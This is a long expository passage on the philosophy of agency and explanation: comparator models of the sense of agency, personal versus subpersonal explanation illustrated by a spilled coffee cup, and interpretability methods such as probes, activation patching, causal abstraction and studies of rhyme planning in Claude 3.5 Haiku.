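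Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen combined the two approaches in 2008 by distinguishing a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* describes the feeling as a basic sensation that relies on signals from movement and the senses, and the judgement as a conscious evaluation, which researchers mainly measure with questionnaires. They measure the feeling indirectly, for example through intentional binding, in which people perceive a voluntary movement and its effect as closer together in time than they are. On the 2008 account, the comparator's output is one of several cues to the feeling. According to *The Forward Model*, the judgement then requires areas in the prefrontal cortex to combine the prediction error with beliefs and knowledge of the context.

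The weight of each cue depends on how reliable it is, much as the Kalman filter weights prediction and feedback. Suppose the comparator's cue supports agency with a strength of 0.4 and the visible result supports it with a strength of 0.9. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the combined value is:

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.525

If the woman's hand is numb and the weights are reversed, the value rises to 0.775. This flexibility is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a theorist could obtain any value between 0.4 and 0.9 by choosing the weights after the experiment. The theory makes a definite prediction only if someone has measured the reliability of the cues separately.

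In 2012, Glenn Carruthers defended the comparator model partly by arguing that the rival theory might be untestable and that the comparator therefore had better support at the time. He accepted that the model needs adjusting case by case to fit awkward results. Christensen and Grünbaum take these adjustments as a sign that the comparator is not sufficient.

Carruthers also answered the common objection that people can experience agency without feedback. For example, the patients of Desmurget and colleagues believed they had moved when their muscles were inactive. A defender could explain such cases by appealing to the comparison between desired and predicted states, which needs no feedback, but this replaces the original hypothesis with another.

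### Would an unfelt comparator fit the data equally well?

A more basic objection is that the comparator may control movement without producing any feeling. Grünbaum (2015), in *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, argues that researchers have not shown their results to be more probable if the comparator produces a distinctive feeling than if it does not. His argument relies on a general rule about evidence:

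odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | felt) / P(data | unfelt)

The last part compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Suppose experimenters delay a video image of the woman's moving hand, and she reports less control. If she feels the comparator's output, the mismatch may have weakened the feeling. If she does not feel it, she may have seen the image lag and concluded that something was interfering. If her report has a probability of 0.8 under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the experiment favours neither.

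This objection is strong because the mismatch is plainly visible on a screen in most experiments. It shows that lower ratings after a visible distortion are poor evidence that people feel the comparator's output, but it does not show that they don't feel it. The corrections people make without noticing are more informative, and they are easier to explain if the comparator's output is normally unconscious.

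### Goals or predictions?

*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people compare feedback directly with their goal rather than with a prediction. The goal and the prediction usually match, because people expect their actions to succeed. To test this proposal, the researchers therefore created cases in which a bad movement led to the intended result or a good movement did not.

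In each of two experiments, sixteen people moved a pen quickly across a tablet to hit a target at the edge of a screen. A cloak hid their arms, and the cursor was invisible during the movement. The target turned green to signal a hit or red to signal a miss, but for many hits and near misses the colour was wrong half the time. After some trials, participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour. The two theories predict different ratings for movements that missed.

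| Movement | Colour shown | Rating if people use the prediction | Rating if people use the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High | High |
| Hit | Red | Low | Low |
| Miss | Green | Low | High |
| Miss | Red | High | Low |

The ratings followed the goal. They were about 21 points higher for green than for red in the first experiment, and 36 to 39 points higher in the second. In every analysis, the data were at least 10⁹² times more probable under the goal pattern than under the prediction pattern. This factor is so large partly because the statistical model allowed people to differ in their average ratings but not in how strongly the colour affected them. Even so, the colour clearly affected the ratings far more than the movement did.

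One reply is that the forward model's predictions were too imprecise to register the misses. The second experiment therefore included misses of up to 120 pixels from the target's edge (roughly 1.5 cm on the tablet, or a directional error of about 10 to 14 degrees). The size of the miss did not detectably affect the ratings. Schreiner and colleagues argue that predictions too imprecise to register such errors would be of little use for experiencing control. But Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants failed to notice deviations nearly as large, even though their hand movements compensated for them. The motor system may have registered the misses without the participants feeling them, which would count against a comparator whose output is felt but not against forward models.

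The design also weakened the link between movement and colour that a forward model would need. In the second experiment, hits and near misses were equally likely to turn the target green, so within that range the movement carried no information about the colour. A forward model that learns from its errors should soon stop predicting green after a good movement. Schreiner and colleagues checked whether participants had learned new links between movements and colours by testing whether their movements were more variable in the second experiment, and found weak evidence that they were not. But a forward model could lose an old link without the movements becoming more variable.

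Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that people like to take credit for success and avoid blame for failure. Green was both the intended colour and the good result, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Asking people to miss on purpose would be one way to separate them.

Other experiments favour predictions. In one by Atsushi Sato and Asako Yasuda, discussed by Schreiner and colleagues, each of two keys normally produced its own tone. Even when people pressed the wrong key, they felt less agency if its tone was not the usual one. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) describes another in which people moved a cursor to touch falling targets. When the experimenters disturbed the cursor or awarded false hits, people's ratings of control depended more on how well the cursor followed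 their hand than on how many targets they seemed to touch.

### Movements and their effects

Schreiner and colleagues asked participants about the colour of a target. Christensen and Grünbaum argue that this is a different matter from whether a person feels that she is moving. They call the sense of agency for bodily movements narrow and the sense of agency for outside events broad, and criticise researchers for using one comparator to explain both. The same finger movement can ring a doorbell or turn on a light, and a car engine starts only some time after the driver turns the key. Predicting such effects requires experience of doorbells, switches and engines. It is more plausible that a copy of a motor command is used to predict how the moving finger will feel.

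They think the narrow sense of agency has a simpler explanation. The motor command or its efference copy might produce the feeling directly, without any comparison. To test this, they tried to make people feel that they had moved when a machine had moved them. In one experiment, nine people had to lift their index finger when a green light came on and keep still when a yellow one did. A mechanical hand lifted the finger on half of each person's 400 trials. In all 3,600 trials, participants claimed only 11 times to have moved after a yellow light without any muscle activity, and the machine did not make such mistakes more common.

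In the other experiment, 14 people prepared to lift one finger and sometimes had to switch to another at the last moment. On some of these trials, the machine moved the finger they had prepared to lift. Again, they did not mistake the machine's movement for their own more often.

Christensen and Grünbaum conclude cautiously that these results favour the motor signal over the comparator. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparator model predicts an illusion only if the forward model has predicted the movement. A participant who successfully kept still may have sent no command, so there may have been no prediction for the machine's movement to match. Christensen and Grünbaum expected preparation to be enough to generate a prediction, since other studies suggest that efference copies arise before the final command. They also acknowledge that the machine may have moved the finger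 at slightly the wrong time. A better test would first establish that a prediction was present.

Charalampaki and colleagues compared the sense of agency over movements and over outside events in a single task. Forty people used a lever to throw a virtual ball, attached to a pole by a rope, at a target behind the pole. They threw twice on each trial. The screen showed one throw accurately. For the other, it showed either the lever at the wrong angle or the ball on the wrong path, but the ball still hit or missed as it would have without the distortion. Participants chose the throw over which they had felt more control and rated their confidence in this choice. A computer adjusted the distortions so that participants correctly identified the undistorted throw about 71% of the time in both conditions.

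The researchers then calculated how well each person's confidence tracked her accuracy:

Mratio = meta-d′ / d′

d′ measures how well a participant told the two throws apart, and meta-d′ measures how well her confidence separated right choices from wrong ones. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, her confidence drew on all the information behind her choice. The average ratio was 0.84 when the lever was wrong and 0.82 when the ball was wrong, and these data were more than five times as likely if the two conditions did not differ as if they did. However, a participant's ratio in one condition did not predict her ratio in the other (correlation 0.06).

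Charalampaki and colleagues had expected the averages to differ. They suggest that if a single comparator handled both kinds of mismatch, the two ratios should be correlated, so the lack of a clear correlation may point to separate processes. But plausible correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.36, and they had chosen the sample size to compare averages. The ratios also varied widely, and measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are.

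Scalp electrical activity differed between the conditions when participants made their choices, a finding the researchers describe as exploratory. The two distortions also looked different and occurred at different times, so the difference in activity could arise without two comparators. The study gives a reason not to assume that agency for a lever and agency for a ball are the same, but it does not show that they have different causes.

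### Can the model apply to thought?

Frith wanted one mechanism to explain both delusions of control and thought insertion, the experience of having somebody else's thoughts in one's mind. Gallagher objected that predicting one's own thoughts makes little sense. The woman can predict that her hand will be at the cup before it gets there, but if she consciously predicts that she will think "the coffee is cold", she has already thought it. In 1999, John Campbell had suggested that an unconscious comparator might keep thoughts on track. Gallagher replied that such a comparator would be redundant, because people can keep their thoughts on track consciously. He also pointed out that many thoughts come to mind unpredicted and still feel like one's own.

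Lukitsch tries to answer these objections with a version of the model in which a prediction also acts as a command, as it does in active inference. On this view, predicting a thought is part of producing it, so the prediction does not have to be a second copy of the thought. A vague sense of where a thought is going gradually becomes more specific. The sense of agency comes from reducing prediction errors over time, in thought as in movement. An unexpected thought feels like one's own if the error it causes soon disappears, and an inserted thought is one whose error persists.

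The main difficulty is explaining what would produce an error in the case of thoughts. When the woman reaches, her eyes and muscles supply signals that can contradict a prediction about her hand. If predicting a thought is the same as thinking it, there seems to be no comparable signal to contradict the prediction. A thought can fail to follow from the previous one or to answer the question she was considering, but that is an error of relevance, and the theory would need to explain how the brain computes it. Lukitsch claims only that a unified account is conceptually possible. He cites, among other evidence, a finding that intentional binding also occurs with mental actions, which suggests a similarity to bodily actions but does not identify the mechanism.

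### From a mismatch to an experience

Even for simple movements, a match between prediction and feedback cannot be enough for the sense of agency. If the woman sits still, her motor system predicts no movement and she feels none. The two match perfectly, but she does not feel that she is doing anything with her arm. Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues also argued in 2019 that a match is not enough. The model needs at least a second signal to show that a command was sent, which Christensen and Grünbaum's motor-signal model provides.

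They also point out that the model uses the same comparison for opposite purposes. A better match weakens the sensation in sensory attenuation, but it is supposed to strengthen the sense of agency, so something must turn a small error into a strong signal. That step would be easy to add to a diagram, but nobody has yet proposed a mechanism for it in the brain.

It is harder to explain how the signal comes to be about the woman. The difference between a predicted and an actual position has content, if any, about her hand, whereas "I am doing this" is about her as an agent. For judgements of agency, inference could supply the missing step, as Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen propose. She believes that small errors normally mean she is in control, or has learned to respond as if they do. Inference cannot supply that step for the more basic feeling unless the feeling is itself a simple kind of judgement.

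The signal must also become conscious. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* observes that standard accounts list the representations and computations that cause the sense of agency, and treat it as one more representation in the same causal chain. But if the earlier arguments are right, the motor system contains many representations. People are unaware of most of them, so describing the sense of agency as another representation does not explain why it is felt.

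No version of the comparator model explains how a comparison leads to an experience of control. Frith's later account assumes that healthy people are aware of their predictions and that some patients are not. Weighting several cues instead of one explains why reports of agency change with the situation, but not why any of the cues leads to an experience. Lukitsch comes closest to describing what acting is like, because people do feel resistance and the effort of overcoming it. But the motor system also reduces errors during the corrections that Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants did not notice, so reducing errors is not sufficient for the experience either.

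The comparator could still be one of the causes of the experience, even if nobody can explain how. To test this, researchers would need to change the prediction without showing people that anything is wrong. For example, they could briefly disrupt someone's cerebellum while she makes a simple movement with her eyes closed, choosing a movement that stays accurate despite the disruption. If her sense of agency depends on the comparison, she should sometimes feel that she did not make the movement herself. She should notice no difference if she does not feel the comparator's output, or if the motor command alone produces the sense of agency.

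## How do explanations of persons and explanations of their parts fit together?

Suppose the woman's taxi arrives early. She reaches for her cup to finish her coffee, lifts it too hard and knocks over the jug. One explanation is that she was hurrying. Another is that her motor system predicted a heavier cup, because her brother had drunk half the coffee while she looked for her coat. Both may be true. The explanatory interface problem, which José Bermúdez discussed in a 2005 introduction to the philosophy of psychology, is how such explanations are related.

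The motor explanation is easy to make precise. If a full cup weighs 4 newtons and the half-full one weighs 2.5, a command suited to the full cup makes her push upwards with 1.5 newtons too much force. If her hand and the cup together have a mass of 0.75 kg, the extra force accelerates them at 2 metres per second squared. By the time feedback arrives, a tenth of a second later, the cup is 1 cm too high and rising 20 cm per second too fast. The calculation uses only physical quantities, none of which appear in her own explanation about the taxi.

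Drayson's 2024 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the interface problem from the mind-body problem, which is about whether minds are physical. Someone who is certain that the woman is entirely physical still has to explain how her hurrying is related to the prediction.

### Reasons and mechanisms

Autonomists think the two kinds of explanation are independent because they must meet different standards. In 1956, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished a "space of reasons", governed by norms about what people ought to think, from the domain of natural causes. John McDowell puts everyday psychology in the space of reasons. On his view, we explain an action by showing that it was at least roughly what the person rationally ought to have done. The woman believed that her taxi was waiting and did not want to miss her train, so it made sense to hurry.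 Her motor system enabled her to lift the cup, but describing how it did so is not an alternative to explaining her action by her reasons.

Donald Davidson also thought that norms of rationality make personal explanations autonomous, but he held that every mental event is identical to a physical event. Her decision to hurry would then be an event in her brain, although no law of neuroscience would describe it as a decision. Drayson points out that McDowell and Hornsby reject even this identity.

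The spill is an awkward case for autonomists because the woman had no reason to knock over the cup. Her reasons explain why she reached quickly. In his 1971 paper "Agency", Davidson answered part of this problem by arguing that something a person does by accident is still her action if it is the same event as something she did intentionally. The woman meant to lift the cup, and her lifting it was also her knocking it over. If her brother had jogged her elbow, the spill would not have been her action. But Davidson's argument doesn't explain why the lift went wrong, and to explain that, an autonomist has to turn to the motor system. The two explanations may be of different kinds, but neither is a complete account of the accident.

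Some autonomists go further and object to describing parts of the brain in terms of what they represent. Jurjako (2024), in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, discusses an example from Jerome Wakefield, a theorist of mental disorder. A gosling normally becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. If it sees a fox first and follows that instead, Wakefield says, it has a mental dysfunction but no brain dysfunction, because its neurons worked as they should and the mistake is in what the stored image represents. Jurjako replies that Wakefield simply assumes that descriptions of the brain must leave out what its states represent, and that psychiatry does not follow this rule.

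Motor control research does not follow it either. The woman's neurons may all have worked normally, even though the prediction that the cup was full was wrong. If Egan is right that such content is a gloss, calling the prediction wrong is only a convenient way of speaking. Otherwise, states of a part of the woman can be correct or incorrect. McDowell could accept this, because a prediction can be false without being irrational.

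### Taking an ability apart

Defenders of functional decomposition (or functional analysis), including Lycan and Dennett in his later work, would treat the woman's ability to lift cups like her ability to reach for them, and break it down into estimating the weight, choosing a grip, setting the force and correcting errors. They would explain the spill as a failure in estimating the weight.

Hurrying needs to be decomposed too. Perhaps one component sets how much accuracy the motor system gives up for speed. This would explain how hurrying makes spills more likely in general, but we would still need to mention the taxi to explain why she was hurrying at that moment. Decomposition explains her abilities, and most explanations of particular actions take those abilities for granted. Lycan makes the stronger claim that each of her beliefs and desires is a state of one of her subsystems. If so,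 her belief about the taxi is among the causes that a subpersonal theory should describe.

Fodor also placed beliefs inside the brain, but he held that to have a belief is to stand in a computational relation to an inner symbol. One symbol in the woman's brain might mean that the taxi is here, and another that she should hurry if it is. A process that responds only to the form of these symbols could produce a third, meaning that she should hurry. The steps of the computation would mirror the steps of her reasoning, and neurons could carry the symbols as voltages carry the ones and zeros in a computer. On this view, the subpersonal explanation of why she hurried has the same structure as the personal one.

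The prediction of a heavy cup may not mirror anything at the level of the person. Fodor accepted that many inner operations correspond to nothing that a person does. The person lifting the cup might have believed that it was full, and this belief might have set the prediction, but motor predictions can also differ from what people believe. In an experiment published in 2000, Randall Flanagan and Michael Beltzner had people repeatedly lift a large and a small cube of equal weight. At first, participants used too much force on the large cube and too little on the small one. After several lifts, their motor systems had learned to use the right force for both, but the participants still judged the small cube to be heavier.

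### Can findings about the parts change what we say about the person?

In 2000, the philosopher Martin Davies defended a position he called interaction without reduction. He thought that personal explanations cannot be reduced to subpersonal ones but can depend on assumptions about what happens inside a person, which may turn out to be false. For instance, if we explain the spill by saying that the woman was hurrying, we assume that her haste affected how she lifted the cup. If recordings showed that she had lifted it no faster than usual, her haste would be a poor explanation of the spill, even if she felt rushed.

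Everyday psychology can also guide research on the brain. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* calls it a rough guide that researchers would be unwise to ignore at the start of an inquiry. Someone studying spills, for example, would sensibly begin by comparing hurried lifts with unhurried ones. But everyday psychology leaves things out, such as the possibility that recognising faces is a special kind of seeing. People do not ordinarily think of it that way, although many researchers believe that part of the brain is dedicated to it.

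Findings about the parts might also lead us to revise everyday concepts. In 1969, Dennett proposed replacing the ordinary concept of awareness with two. A person is aware₁ of something if that content reaches the part of her that controls speech, so that she can report it, and aware₂ of it if the content helps to direct her current behaviour. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* quotes him as saying that the new terms still apply to persons but have subpersonal criteria. Flanagan and Beltzner's participants were aware₁ of a difference in weight between the cubes and aware₂ that there was none. If the woman had watched her brother drink, she could have been aware₁ that her cup was half empty while being aware₂ of it as full, so "She thought it was full" would be false of her in the first sense and true in the second.

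Dennett's revision keeps a role for persons in explanation. A more radical strategy is to explain what people do in terms of neurons, without using functions or symbols as intermediaries. *A plea for a more dialectical relationship between personal and subpersonal levels* raises a difficulty for defining the personal in terms of the subpersonal, since we may need everyday concepts to decide which subpersonal processes count as mental. Both a weight prediction and a spinal reflex affected the woman's arm. If we call only the prediction mental, this may be because it resembles what we call "expecting" in a person.

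### Is there a personal level at all?

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert argues that there is no personal level, either as a separate layer of reality or as an independent set of causal explanations. He does not deny that people have beliefs and desires. He claims that the best models of behaviour combine these with states that philosophers call subpersonal, and that the models do not depend on sorting them into levels. A model of the spill might include how rushed the woman felt, whether she had seen her brother drink, what weight her motor system predicted and how late the feedback was. Her belief about the taxi and her motor system's prediction would then both be among the causes in a single model.

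As part of his evidence, Rupert says in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* that he has found no case in which cognitive scientists rejected an otherwise better model because a rival agreed with what philosophers claim to know about persons without experiments. He also doesn't think that a person and her visual cortex belong to different levels of reality just because she sees a tree and her visual cortex does not. A man's body has a height and his arm has only a length, but nobody concludes that bodies and arms belong to different levels.

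Mixed models are probably the best way to predict spills. They can include the woman's belief that her taxi had come, but we can't tell from them whether this was a good reason to hurry. Rupert could allow that question without accepting a separate level of reality, since evaluating a cause doesn't require placing it on one. His argument is a stronger objection to philosophers who claim to know in advance which states belong to the whole person. Tyler Burge, for example, says it is a priori that perceptual states are states of the individual.

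Westfall, in *Constructing Persons*, wants to keep the distinction but thinks that people's own psychology creates it. He begins with what he calls the plurality problem, which is that we ascribe beliefs, pains, moods, skills and character traits to people, and these seem to have no single feature in common. For instance, not all of them are conscious, and they have different functions. Westfall proposes that a psychological kind is personal if it corresponds to one that everyday psychology recognises. He compares this with money. A piece of metal is a dime partly because of how the mint produced it and partly because of the rules people accept about what counts as a dime. Facts about how people understand each other play the same role for the mind as those rules do for money.

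This account fits the coffee spill better than one based only on reasons. "She's clumsy" and "She was in a bad mood" are obviously explanations of a person, although neither gives a reason for spilling coffee. The drawback is that the boundary between personal and subpersonal could move. If everyday psychology came to include motor predictions, they would become personal without any change in how they work. Westfall accepts that the boundary may be somewhat relative in this way if cultures differ in the basic kinds of mental state they recognise.

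Dänzer (2023) focuses more on what the personal/subpersonal distinction applies to than on what makes a state personal. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* applies it first to descriptive statements and only then to explanations, which inherit their status from the statements in them. A statement is personal or subpersonal depending on what it is "transparently about". "She was hurrying" is openly about a person, and "her motor system predicted a full cup" is openly about a part of her, even if the same brain state turns out to make both true. Dänzer also wants the distinction to be "thin", meaning that it does not assume any particular theory of how persons and their parts are related.

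Dänzer's approach avoids a difficulty for Drayson, who treats subpersonal explanations as vertical. The explanation that cites the prediction is horizontal, but for Dänzer this doesn't affect whether it is subpersonal. The full explanation is that the woman knocked over the cup because her motor system predicted a heavier one. This combines a statement about her with a statement about a part of her, so it seems most natural to call it mixed. Dänzer's distinction can therefore apply to the components of the models that Rupert recommends without requiring separate levels of reality.

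A pragmatist starts from what the person asking for an explanation wants to know. Jurjako and Sam Wilkinson made a pragmatist proposal about the distinction in 2025, and Wilkinson's earlier paper, *Levels and kinds of explanation* (2014), contains a version that applies easily to the spill. Wilkinson holds that an explanation is a good answer to a question, and that personal explanations answer "why" questions that ask for somebody's reasons. Other questions ask how something came about. We can expect a reason if we ask why there is a stop sign at the end of a road, but not if we ask why somebody has a nervous tic.

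When the woman's brother asks "Why did you knock over the cup?", he may be asking for her reason or for how it happened. She didn't have a reason, but the taxi and the predicted weight are both relevant to how it happened. Wilkinson's distinction between these questions is useful, but his claim that reasons do not explain by giving us causal understanding is harder to accept, because her brother wants to know whether the taxi actually made her hurry.

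### Do autonomy and decomposition compete?

Bermúdez treated autonomy and decomposition as rival views. Drayson disagrees because she thinks their defenders have drawn different distinctions. McDowell and Hornsby contrast explanations that give reasons with explanations that cite natural laws or mechanisms, and regard the second kind as physiology. Dennett, as she reads him, regarded explanations of persons and of their parts as equally psychological. An autonomist might therefore refuse to count "her motor system predicted a heavier cup" as a subpersonal explanation until it was restated without the word "predicted". *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* argues against Drayson that both sides can accept a neutral distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation while disagreeing about how the two are related.

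Dennett's view that explanations of the nervous system are no longer about pain supports this reply up to a point. It is an autonomist claim, so his distinction cannot have ruled out autonomy. But it does not support McDowell's grounds for autonomy because, as Drayson points out, explanations that cite pain are not the reason-giving explanations McDowell has in mind. Someone who cries out when she burns her hand need not be following any norm of rationality.

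Dennett's remarks on awareness fit neither view well. If explanations in terms of awareness were autonomous, facts about a speech centre could not help to define awareness. He also wasn't breaking awareness down into simpler abilities, since each of his new terms applies to the whole person. He seems to have thought that different everyday concepts relate to the brain in different ways. This counts against Drayson's claim that only functionalist views address his distinction, though she agrees that the distinction by itself leaves the relation open.

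Dänzer mentions another problem for her reading. Dennett rejected ascribing beliefs and inferences to subsystems in 1969 and fully endorsed the practice only in 1978, so it is doubtful that he first drew the distinction to defend it. Dänzer still thinks Dennett's distinction was probably neutral throughout, because otherwise he would have changed its meaning without saying so.

Whatever Dennett intended in 1969, the views now compete over at least one question, which is whether a complete account of the woman's subsystems would leave anything about her hurrying unexplained. Lycan would say no, because her beliefs and desires are states of those subsystems, while McDowell would say yes, because the account would not show that it made sense for her to hurry. The views need not compete over why the cup rose too fast. Drayson's own encyclopedia entry discusses autonomists alongside the other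 responses to the interface problem, as philosophers who deny that it has a scientific solution.

### Was the spill her fault?

The motor explanation can replace some everyday explanations of the spill. Her brother might say that she thought the cup was full. But if she had just watched him drink half of it and could say so, she did not think it was full in the ordinary sense of "think", and the motor system's prediction explains the spill better.

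It can also correct a mistake about her intentions. Suppose he suspects she spilled the coffee on his newspaper deliberately. If her lifting force was right for a full cup, and her hand began to steady the cup as soon as feedback arrived, an accident is more likely. This evidence isn't conclusive, since she might have lifted the cup too hard on purpose and then pretended to save it.

Her hurrying still helps explain the spill, even given the motor explanation. Suppose she had increased the upward force steadily over a full second. The cup would have left the table when the force reached 2.5 newtons, and a tenth of a second later it would have been only about 1 mm too high. She would have had time to adjust, even with the same wrong prediction. If the prediction had been right, she could probably have hurried without spilling anything. The spill depended on both the hurry and the wrong prediction,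 and the calculation that describes the motor error also shows how much difference the hurry made.

This affects whether she is responsible. Wilkinson compares two plane crashes. If the weather was so bad that no pilot could have landed safely, it is a mistake to look for a bad decision by the pilot. Similarly, if her brother had secretly swapped her cup for a lighter one that looked identical, even a reasonably careful person might have spilled it, and we should not blame her. But if she could see that it was half empty, or could have lifted it more slowly, we might reasonably say that she was careless, because she chose to rush even though she did not choose the force of the lift. Measurements of her arm cannot settle how much care she owed her brother's newspaper when her taxi was waiting, because that is a question about what she ought to have done.

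A wrong prediction is not in itself an excuse, because nearly every clumsy movement involves some error in the motor system. Feeling that the movement was not her own would not excuse her either, though it might be a sign of illness. The motor explanation can excuse her if it shows that she lacked an ability most people have. Someone with damage to her cerebellum may be unable to lift a cup smoothly however carefully she tries. We should not blame her for the unsteady lift, but we might still blame her for putting a full cup beside her brother's laptop if she knew about her condition.

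## When does an internal state of a neural network count as a representation that causes its output?

Researchers explain the behavior of artificial neural networks in much the same way as neuroscientists explain a reach. They report, for example, that a language model (a network that produces text) represents a rhyming word before it produces the line ending in that word, and that this representation shapes the line. This claim has the same form as the claim that a motor intention caused the woman's hand to close on her cup.

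An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the activations in earlier layers, weighted by the strengths of the connections. Training adjusts these strengths until the outputs are good enough. A language model's input is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every layer has a list of activations for each token, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

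Training sets a network's connections, so the people who build it don't know how it works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes it as a search for mechanisms, meaning parts whose organized activity produces what the network does. Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a "representation", which makes the question in the heading trivial, since every network is full of such patterns. The question is substantive if a representation has to stand for something and be able to represent it accurately or inaccurately.

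### Three tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns conditions that many philosophers accept into tests that researchers can run. A state represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. She applies the tests only to subpersonal representations and leaves open which philosophical account of content is correct.

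One of her examples is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation is true only if some state of the model represents parts of speech and that state represented "waltzes" as a verb.

Researchers usually test whether a network's activations carry information about a property by training a probe, a separate and much simpler program that predicts the property from the activations. For example, they would record the network's activations for thousands of words that people have labelled as nouns or verbs, train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates the method with a network that learned to play the board game Othello, where a probe uses the activations to predict what is on a particular square.

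Harding measures the information in the standard way:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before we look at the pattern of activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Z is whether a word is a noun or a verb, and the two are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So if the loss in this example is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about Z. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better probe might succeed.

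A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Similarly, an experimenter may be able to read the position of a cup from neurons that play no part in reaching for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning.

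To test whether a network uses the information in a state, researchers have to intervene on its activations. They can remove information (ablation), replace the state with the corresponding state from another run (activation patching), or add a fixed vector to it (steering). Harding requires the intervention to change only the information about one property, and the output to change in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, each should get about 50%. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has changed the verb's tense, but this isn't evidence that the state carried the subject's number.

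To test for misrepresentation, a researcher could change the state for "waltzes" from verb to noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original verb state explains its mistake. Conversely, inserting a wrong value into a run that was going well should make the output wrong in a way that follows from that value. In the motor example, the hand's position was estimated 1.5 cm too far forward, and the hand landed 1.5 cm short of the cup.

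*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this last condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. A model could represent "waltzes" correctly and still reject the sentence because of a fault in a later layer. Even if misrepresentation is not part of the definition, errors that follow the changed state are still useful evidence of the state's content.

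### Swapping states between runs

Causal abstraction extends these tests to hypotheses about a whole computation. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a causal model with a few variables and specifies which state of the network corresponds to each variable. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the model always has the same effect as changing the corresponding state in the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2021.

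Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that one of its states stores the sum of the first two. When the input is (1, 2, 3), the state should store 3 and the output should be 6. When the input is (4, 5, 6), the state should store 9 and the output should be 15. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace this state with the one from the run on (4, 5, 6). The rest of the network should add the third input, 3, to the stored 9, so the hypothesis predicts an output of 12, which neither input would normally produce.

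If the output is 12, the state makes a difference, but it might not store the sum of the first two numbers. The table shows what would happen under other hypotheses, and what would happen if the inserted state came from a run on (2, 4, 8) instead.

| What the state stores | Output with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the state from (2, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 9 |
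| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of the first and third numbers | 12 | 12 |
| The first number only | 9 | 7 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 | 14 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The swap with (2, 4, 8) can distinguish the three sums of two numbers, but the swap with (4, 5, 6) cannot, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is exactly 3 larger than the number it replaces. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the general problem as confusing causal relevance with causal role. An intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. They recommend stating the operation the component is supposed to perform, and working out which quantities should change after an intervention and which should not.

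In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to complete a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". The researchers suspected that the model had first identified the state as Texas. When they suppressed the activity associated with Texas and inserted activity associated with California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is what we would expect if the model looks up the capital of whichever state it has identified.

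### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found evidence that the model had candidates for the last word before it began the second line, although they had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

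Single units in a language model typically respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to approximate the model's computations using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts in which it was active. At the line break before the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. Because these features belong to the second network, the researchers tested their importance by intervening on the original model.

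Suppressing "rabbit" tended to make the model end the line with "habit" and change earlier words to suit the new ending. The original line leads up to "rabbit" with a comparison ("like a starving"), which would not suit "habit". Suppressing both words and inserting a feature for "green" was tested at different tokens, but it changed the last word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The inserted word could override the rhyme. After a first line ending in "fall", for example, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

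Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. They also chose their case studies because the method had worked, and they say it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme in advance, but not that it usually does.

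### Is a planned word like a motor intention?

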